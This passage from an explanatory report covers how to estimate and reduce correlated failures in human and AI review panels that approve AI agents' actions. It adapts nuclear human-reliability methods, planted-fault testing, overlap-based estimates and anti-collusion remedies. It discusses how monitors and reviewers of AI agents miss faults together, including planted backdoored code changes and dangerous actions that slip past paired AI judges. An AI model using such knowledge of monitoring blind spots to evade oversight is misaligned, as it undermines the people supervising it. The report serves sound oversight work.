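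The assumed basic error rate also has a large effect. Yang and Park set p at 0.001, a standard value from SPAR-H, because they thought earlier errors had already influenced every failure rate in the data. But the students failed some actions much more often than that. In one pair of actions, the second failed about 53% of the time after the first had failed, which gives an estimate of 53% for a. The second action failed in about a third of all trials, and using that rate as p lowers the estimate to 30%. That may be too low, since the overall rate could include some dependence, but setting p at 0.001 attributes almost every failure that followed a failure of the first action to that earlier failure.

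The study's greatest limitation for review panels is that each pair consists of successive actions by the same operator. A student who is tired or has misunderstood the plant may fail both actions. Two reviewers may share training and a screen, but they do not share one person's fatigue or ability. An organisation could therefore use the study's formula with its own counts, but the study's estimates are weak evidence of how often two people miss the same case.

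In a preliminary regression, dependence was weaker when the two actions took place in different parts of the display. That would be consistent with a benefit from giving reviewers different screens, but the regression explained only about a third of the variation.

### Minimum values for joint human error

If a crew can prevent an accident with any one of five actions, each with an error probability of 0.01, multiplying those probabilities gives a joint failure probability of one in ten billion. Safety software usually discards accident sequences below a certain probability, so an unrealistically low product can remove a dangerous sequence from the results without anyone noticing.

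The NRC guidance of 2005 therefore suggests a floor of about 0.00001 for the combined probability of all the human errors in a sequence, unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The guidance explains that it is hard to rule out shared causes that analysts usually leave out, "even a heart attack". In the example, this floor is 100,000 times the product.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the number may have been meant as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but many people have treated it as an absolute limit. When EPRI informally surveyed utilities in 2010, three of the six that replied set no minimum probability for combinations of errors, and the other three used minimums between 0.0000005 and 0.00001.

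EPRI proposed a floor of 0.00001 for actions with low dependence, 0.000001 for actions with very low dependence, and no floor for independent actions. To count as independent, the actions had to serve different safety functions and take place at different times, and the crew had to succeed at something in between, which would show that it had regained a correct understanding of the plant.

Presley and colleagues accept some of the reasons for a floor. Methods for estimating dependence vary in quality, and none covers every influence, such as an organisation's safety culture. But they object to applying one value everywhere:

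- **Double counting.** Suppose a heart attack with probability 0.00001 would defeat either of two series of actions. A model that applies the floor to each series separately gives a total of 0.00002, although there is only one heart attack.
- **Distorted rankings.** An accident that the crew has five chances to stop can look as likely as one with only two. In AI review, a very good panel could look no safer than a mediocre one.
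- **No guidance on improvement.** The floor stands for unknown causes, so it gives no indication of what to fix.

They recommend using the floor as a test instead. The analyst calculates the risk without the floor and then with it. If the floor changes the decision, the analyst examines the sequences responsible and explains in detail why the crew would or would not fail in them. Otherwise, the uncertainty doesn't matter. They admit that neither 0.00001 nor 0.000001 has any particular technical basis.

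An AI company could use the same test, but the nuclear floor of 0.00001 would seldom affect its estimates. For three reviewers with p = 0.1, the product is 0.001, a hundred times the floor. The floor is useful against absurdly small numbers, but it doesn't correct ordinary underestimates, such as those that a faulty approval screen causes.

### Why the second error becomes likelier

NRC staff have since developed a method for analyzing how a first error changes the situation for the person who acts next. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) distinguishes three mechanisms. A first error can make the next task harder, for example by leaving less time for it. The two tasks can compete for the same staff or equipment. The misunderstanding behind the first error can also carry over to the second task.

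*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022), a shorter account by the same team, sets out the steps. The analyst first checks whether the two tasks involve the same systems, people, location or procedure, or happen close together in time. If none of these applies, the analyst treats the errors as independent. The analyst treats the second error as certain if both tasks use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first error, and nobody has a chance to recover between the tasks.

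In all other cases, the analyst lists the ways in which the first error could affect the second task, and drops any that training or other safeguards make unlikely. Each remaining factor receives a probability. For one kind of carried-over misunderstanding, the values are 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on how badly the first error distorts the second person's picture of the situation. If p is the second person's basic error probability and d₁, d₂ and so on are the values for the remaining factors, then

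P(second error, given the first) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

A more detailed version recalculates the second error probability from the changed working conditions.

With a single factor, the formula reduces to d + (1 − d)p, the same as THERP's, and d = 0.05 gives THERP's "low" level. The improvement over THERP is that each value of d comes with a reason, so an organisation can see what it might change. Suppose the first reviewer approves a dangerous command and leaves the note "routine cleanup script". If the second reviewer has p = 0.1 and the note gives them a completely wrong picture (d = 0.3), their conditional error probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37. An analyst might drop this factor if the second reviewer had to read the full log before the note.

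The method fits this kind of sequential review better than blinded review. A blinded reviewer never learns of a colleague's miss, so the miss cannot change their working conditions. Both may still fail for a shared reason, such as a hard case. The rule about faulty procedures covers one shared cause, but the method mainly covers effects of the first error on the second. A model of common causes or varying difficulty suits blinded panels better. IDHEAS-DEP also handles errors in pairs, so it doesn't solve the problem of the third reviewer. It covers only increases in error, so it doesn't account for the benefit of a second reviewer who is strong where the first is weak.

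A newer method from EPRI (2026) brings the equipment and human approaches closer together. It splits each human failure into an independent part, a part from known shared causes and a part from unknown ones, with a minimum joint value for the unknown part. Applied to a panel of reviewers, the same idea gives

P(joint failure) ≈ product of the independent parts + known shared causes + allowance for unknown ones

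Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of bad cases. A faulty screen makes all three miss the same 0.5% of cases, a misleading AI summary another 0.3%, and unknown causes perhaps 0.2%. Each reviewer's probability of missing a case independently is then 0.09, and the probability that all three miss it is 0.09³ + 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.002, or about 0.0107. Unlike a single β, this sum shows that repairing the screen would remove almost half of the risk.

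### Methods that assume honest error

Nuclear risk models generally assume that operators trust and follow their procedures. Presley and colleagues explain that analysts therefore usually leave out deliberate violations. The THERP levels, the minimum values and IDHEAS-DEP all estimate how often well-meaning people fail together, so their estimates can be badly wrong when reviewers collude.

Suppose two reviewers work on different systems, in different buildings, at different times and with different procedures. An analyst who followed IDHEAS-DEP would answer no to every question and treat their errors as independent, even if the two had agreed by phone to approve a bad case. No question covers shared pay either. The floor of 0.00001 is too low to correct for this, because the invented panel of three friends in the discussion of collusion had a failure probability of 0.0125, more than a thousand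 times as high.

The beta-factor approach is easier to adapt because its formula works for any event that makes everyone fail, whether or not anyone intended it. An analyst can add collusion to the sum as another shared cause. For the three reviewers above, the probability of joint failure rises from 0.0107 to 0.0112 if they resemble the panel of strangers, whose probability of collusion was 0.0005. If they resemble the friends, it rises to 0.0232, and collusion becomes the largest term in the sum.

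The probability for that term is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate common-cause failures of pumps from past tests because pumps don't choose when to fail. Reviewers who collude may wait until failure would benefit them most, so past tests may not reveal the risk.

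## Measuring dependence in a panel and reducing it

An organisation can measure how often honest reviewers fail together. It gives the panel cases with known faults and compares the fraction that every reviewer misses with the product of their individual miss rates.

American regulators already require tests with known answers in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners examine. Clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose known results they haven't been told. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents at AI companies and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers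 have begun to check the monitors in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

### Running the test

A test of a review panel has five steps:

1. Collect faulty cases of every type that matters, along with sound ones. Without sound cases, a panel that rejected everything would look perfect.
2. Mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work, and make sure that a dangerous command cannot run if the panel approves it.
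3. Have every reviewer judge every test case without seeing the others' verdicts, and record each verdict separately.
4. Count the faulty cases that each reviewer missed and that each combination of reviewers missed.
5. Divide the share that everyone missed by the product of the individual miss rates.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar ratio for one AI system that writes software and another that checks it. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means failures coincide more often than they would by chance. Ghanem recommends calculating it separately for each type of fault, with confidence intervals, and repeating the test whenever either system changes. The test cases should also stay secret and change regularly, because an adversary who knows them can prepare.

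Here are invented results for three reviewers and 1,000 faulty cases:

| Who missed the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 |
| Only A and B | 10 |
| Only A and C | 14 |
| Only B and C | 9 |
| Only A | 64 |
| Only B | 49 |
| Only C | 85 |
| Nobody | 757 |

Out of 1,000 cases, A missed 100, B missed 80 and C missed 120. If their errors were independent, all three would miss about one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.08 × 0.12 = 0.00096). All three missed the same 12 cases, 12.5 times as many as independence predicts. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%, and even its lower end is more than six times the predicted rate.

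Sorting the cases by type can show where to look for a cause. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases were commands too long for the approval screen. A, B and C missed 28, 25 and 30 of these, and all three missed nine. Among the other 900 cases, all three missed three. Long commands are harder on average, but if the reviewers had failed independently within each group, all three would have missed only about 2.5 cases in total, rather than 12. The organisation should therefore examine the nine long commands that all three missed. If the dangerous part of each one lay beyond the edge of the screen, it has found a common cause.

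The overall figure also depends on the mix of test cases. If long commands make up 2% of real faults instead of 10%, the panel's joint failure rate on real faults is about 0.5%, not 1.2%.

### How many faulty cases it takes

A panel with no joint misses in a test may still have a substantial joint failure rate. If its true probability of joint failure is P, the chance of no joint miss in n separate faulty cases is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of P that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. A panel therefore needs about 3,000 faulty cases without a joint miss to support a claim that P is at most 0.001, and about 300,000 to support a claim that it is at most 0.00001.

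These numbers assume no joint misses. A single joint miss in 3,000 cases raises the upper bound to about 0.0016. A panel with a true rate of exactly 0.001 has a 95% chance of at least one joint miss in 3,000 cases, and so of failing the test. A panel with a true rate of 0.0001 would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Few organisations review enough cases for this. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic manually reviews about 50 records of AI agents' activity each week. Even if every record were a planted fault, reviewing 3,000 at that rate would take more than a year, and reviewing 300,000 would take more than a century.

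Measuring individual miss rates takes far fewer cases. About 300 are enough to measure a rate of 10% to within 3.4 percentage points. An organisation can therefore calculate the product long before it has enough data to confirm it. Showing that the product is badly wrong is easier. In the example, 1,000 cases were plenty because 12 joint misses occurred instead of the expected one.

### Planted faults and real faults

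People who plant faults tend to choose ones they can easily think of and describe. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The first set was so basic that the tools found nearly all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader should notice, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best tool found 71 of the new errors. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. Multiplying the miss rates of the eleven tools in Litvak's ranking predicts that all of them would miss only 0.015 errors, although several of the tools are versions of the same model. Litvak does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

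The measured miss rate also depends on how obvious the planted faults are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant, and almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant ones on average.

Testing reviewers only on easy cases understates both their miss rate and the dependence between their errors. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, three reviewers failed together on 7.5% of all bad cases. If the organisation had planted only easy faults, it would have measured a miss rate of 1%, no dependence, and a joint failure rate of one in a million.

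Reviewers may also behave differently during a test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in an open test session where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in ordinary screening, but the radiologists also knew that the second session was a test. Even if three reviewers erred independently, cubing these rates would give a panel miss rate of 2.7% in ordinary work and 0.17% in the open test, so the test would make the panel look about sixteen times as safe as it is.

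None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case during ordinary work, so secret tests are possible. But they are slow, because planting 3,000 cancers at a rate of 50 every nine months would take 45 years.

Planting faults more often may change what the test measures, because reviewers who know that many cases are fakes may simply become more willing to reject. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers searched images for shapes resembling tumours. In one condition, the researchers added enough extra targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and told the volunteers that they had added many. With more realistic shapes, the volunteers found more of the original targets than under ordinary double reading, but they also raised more false alarms.

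These tests reveal almost nothing about collusion, because nobody gains when reviewers approve a planted fault. Suppose three reviewers have agreed to pass one developer's bad cases, which make up 1% of all bad cases, but judge everything else carefully. They could review 3,000 planted faults without a joint miss, which would give an upper bound of 0.001 on their joint failure rate, even though the real rate was at least 0.01.

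### Estimating how many real faults everyone missed

With planted faults, the organisation knows the total. For real faults, the mathematician George Pólya suggested in the 1970s that the overlap between two proofreaders could be used to estimate it. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose a text contains e errors, and the proofreaders find each one with probabilities f₁ and f₂. The first finds a ≈ f₁e errors and the second finds b ≈ f₂e. If they work independently, both find the same c ≈ f₁f₂e errors. Therefore

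ab/c ≈ (f₁e × f₂e)/(f₁f₂e) = e

For example, if one proofreader finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50/40 = 75. Together they have found 70 different errors, so about five remain. Klazar proves that the percentage error of this estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of errors in the text grows, provided the proofreaders are independent.

If both proofreaders tend to find the same errors, c is too large and ab/c is too small. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of 900 easy faults and 91% of 100 hard ones, the same rates as before. Each finds about 900 faults, and about 883 of these are found by both. Pólya's formula then gives a total of 917.4. The reviewers have found 917.1 different faults on average, so the formula implies that less than one remains. In fact, about 83 remain, nearly all of them hard.

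Even when reviewers' errors are dependent, it can still be possible to calculate a useful lower limit on the number of cases they all missed. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) imagine a conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submitted papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The organisers want to know how many acceptable papers no AI reviewer nominated. The same arithmetic applies to wrong approvals as to these wrong rejections. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer nominated 30 that neither of the others did, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12.

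Excluding the papers that the third reviewer nominated, the first reviewer alone nominated 30 accepted papers, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. If the two were independent, they would both have overlooked 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable papers. If they tend to nominate the same papers, the number is *at least* 150. The overlap gives no upper limit, because papers that all three reviewers overlook do not appear in any of the counts. The reviewers may have found as many as 44% of the acceptable papers, or as few as 13% if all 800 papers they passed over were acceptable. The number overlooked can also be below 150 if the reviewers specialise in different subjects.

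Chang and Zhang show that only a check of a random sample of the other 800 papers can establish how many are acceptable without assumptions about the reviewers. By checking 192 papers, the experts could estimate that number to within 50 at 95% confidence, however many reviewers there were. A fourth reviewer interchangeable with the first three would find at most 30 more acceptable papers.

An organisation could similarly have experts re-examine a random sample of the AI outputs that its panel approved. This avoids artificial faults, but it requires a very large sample if undetected faults are rare. Chang and Zhang count a paper as acceptable whenever the expert would accept it, but experts who look for faults in AI outputs can be wrong, and they may overlook the same faults as the panel.

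### Remedies and what they cost

Once an organisation has an idea of why its reviewers fail together, it can choose a remedy for that cause.

| Remedy | Common cause it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded verdicts | Copying and prompting | Reviewers cannot warn each other, and someone must settle more disagreements |
| Different training or methods | Shared blind spots | Hiring from several fields, perhaps with weaker reviewers on average |
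| Different information sources | A faulty screen, log or AI summary | More reading time and a second system to maintain |
| Random assignment | Developers or reviewers choosing who judges a case | A suitable expert may not get the case |
| Rotation | Long-standing relationships | Retraining and lost experience |
| Separate employers and pay | Pressure from one employer | Fees, and access for outsiders to confidential systems |
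| Protected reporting | Silence out of fear of retaliation | Investigating mistaken or malicious reports |

Blinding is probably the cheapest of these measures for work done on a computer. In the Dutch screening programme that alternated between blinded and unblinded review every month, joint failure was almost a third lower with blinding. Ghanem also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see an AI's recommendation, and managers can easily check how often reviewers do this. Neither measure helps with cases that every reviewer finds hard.

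For those cases, the panel needs a reviewer who works differently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that 5.2% of dangerous actions got past both of two AI judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When an AI judge was paired with a set of fixed rules, 1.3% got past both, close to the expected 1.4%. People with different training may not differ as much as an AI judge and a set of rules, so an organisation should test the pair it plans to use.

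Giving one reviewer a different source of information can reduce joint misses even if all the reviewers have the same training. In the invented test, all three reviewers missed nine long commands. If C had read the full log and missed 10% of those commands, the same rate as on the other cases, all three would have missed only about one of the nine. The panel's joint misses would have fallen from 12 to about four.

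Random assignment works best with a large pool. If a company picks panels of three at random from 30 reviewers, any two of them share an average of one case in 145, compared with one in five in a pool of six. Reviewers in the larger pool therefore have little chance to build trust or trade favours. A company that needs specialists can pick at random within each speciality, but this makes the pools smaller.

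Rotation has the most direct experimental evidence. Abbink tested it in *Staff Rotation* (1999), published in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, using a version of a bribery game from earlier work by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and an official who accepted received three times the amount. The official then made either an honest or a manipulated decision. Manipulation raised the firm's earnings from 36 to 56 talers, lowered the official's from 36 to 30, and cost each of the 16 other participants 3. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and be out of the game.

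In the earlier experiment, 18 pairs had stayed together for all 30 rounds. Abbink had 54 new participants play with randomly changing partners.

| | Same partner throughout | New random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Manipulated decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation cut firms' average offer by 44% and cut manipulated decisions by 67%. Both differences were significant. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour.

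Later experiments agree more about rotation's effect on officials than about its effect on firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but that officials accepted fewer bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, but that the effect on firms differed between the countries.

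Abbink's experiment tested rotation under ideal conditions, because the players were anonymous and changed partners every round. Real reviewers can recognise each other and usually stay in a post for months. The experiment also leaves out the cost of training and the loss of experience, which could raise the rate of honest misses. And it concerns the tie between an official and a briber, so a company that also wants to break up ties among reviewers would have to change who sits on a panel together as well as which developers' work they review.

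Using separate employers and pay for reviewers addresses pressure that would affect them even if they never met. In Gujarat, reforms that included assigning and paying auditors independently lowered their miss rate from 65% to 14%.

A protected reporting channel makes an agreement to collude harder to keep secret. In the earlier panel of friends, if it raised each member's chance of reporting the agreement from 20% to 40%, the probability of successful collusion would fall from 0.0064 to 0.0027. A reviewer who is merely afraid to object alone could use the same channel.

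### Grading an auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes grading the independence of anyone who audits an AI agent, instead of just calling them independent or not. An audit gets three grades from 0 to 3:

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
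| What components do they share? | The same AI model, prompts, tools and hosting | No shared AI model, and separate access to the data |
| What evidence does the auditor see? | The agent's own account | Records from secure hardware that can prove which program produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a single weakness may be enough to let a bad system through. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get a 0 if they relied entirely on the agent's own account. If the developer does not disclose which components it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

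A record can also be genuine but incomplete, like the command on the faulty approval screen. The paper describes a web-page monitoring tool that stopped reading at about eight megabytes. A valid digital signature on such a record would prove only that nobody had altered the part the tool had read. The proposal therefore requires each important record to include a note on whether it is complete and what it leaves out.

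The paper also calculates what share of faults different audits would catch and report. An internal team that uses the same AI model as the audited agent and relies on the provider's logs would catch and report 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in those logs. An outside firm with a different model and tamper-proof records would catch and report at least 77.3% of each type of fault considered. Both figures are based on assumed parameters, not measurements. The 5.9% figure assumes that 90% of a same-model auditor's misses have a common cause and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. With other plausible values, it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

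The overall grade can also be misleading. In the same calculation, an internal team with excellent technology and evidence gets an overall grade of 1 but catches at least 51.6% of faults, while an audit with a 2 on every question catches at least 45.8%. Publishing all three grades is therefore better than publishing only the lowest.

The grades compare each auditor only with the system under audit, so two auditors with top grades could still miss the same faults. The component grade covers only technology, so a person who repeats a check by hand shares no components with the AI, even if both find the same cases hard. An organisation could adapt the idea to a human panel by asking the three questions about each pair of reviewers: who controls their careers, which screens and AI assistants they share, and whether they rely on the same records.

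### Stating the estimate

An organisation that reports a panel's risk could set it out in this order:

1. Describe the panel, its approval rule and the kinds of bad case that the estimate covers. Give each reviewer's miss rate under normal working conditions.
2. Give the range from the product to the smallest individual miss rate. In the invented test, this is 0.00096 to 0.08. Reviewers with complementary strengths can do better than the product, but an organisation should claim this only if it has measured it.
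3. State the assumed common-cause share and where it comes from, and show the result for higher and lower values. In the example, shares of 5%, 11% and 30% of the average miss rate give joint failure probabilities of about 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03.
4. Report how many faulty cases the panel has judged and how many everyone missed, here 12 of 1,000. If there were no joint misses, give the upper bound of 3/n.
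5. Make a separate argument about collusion. It should cover who would gain from a bad approval, how often the same people work together, whether anyone can choose the reviewers, and whether a reviewer could safely report an improper offer.

Collusion can double the total, as it did in the invented example of a panel of friends. An organisation that cannot justify any figure for collusion should therefore state that its estimate covers only honest error.
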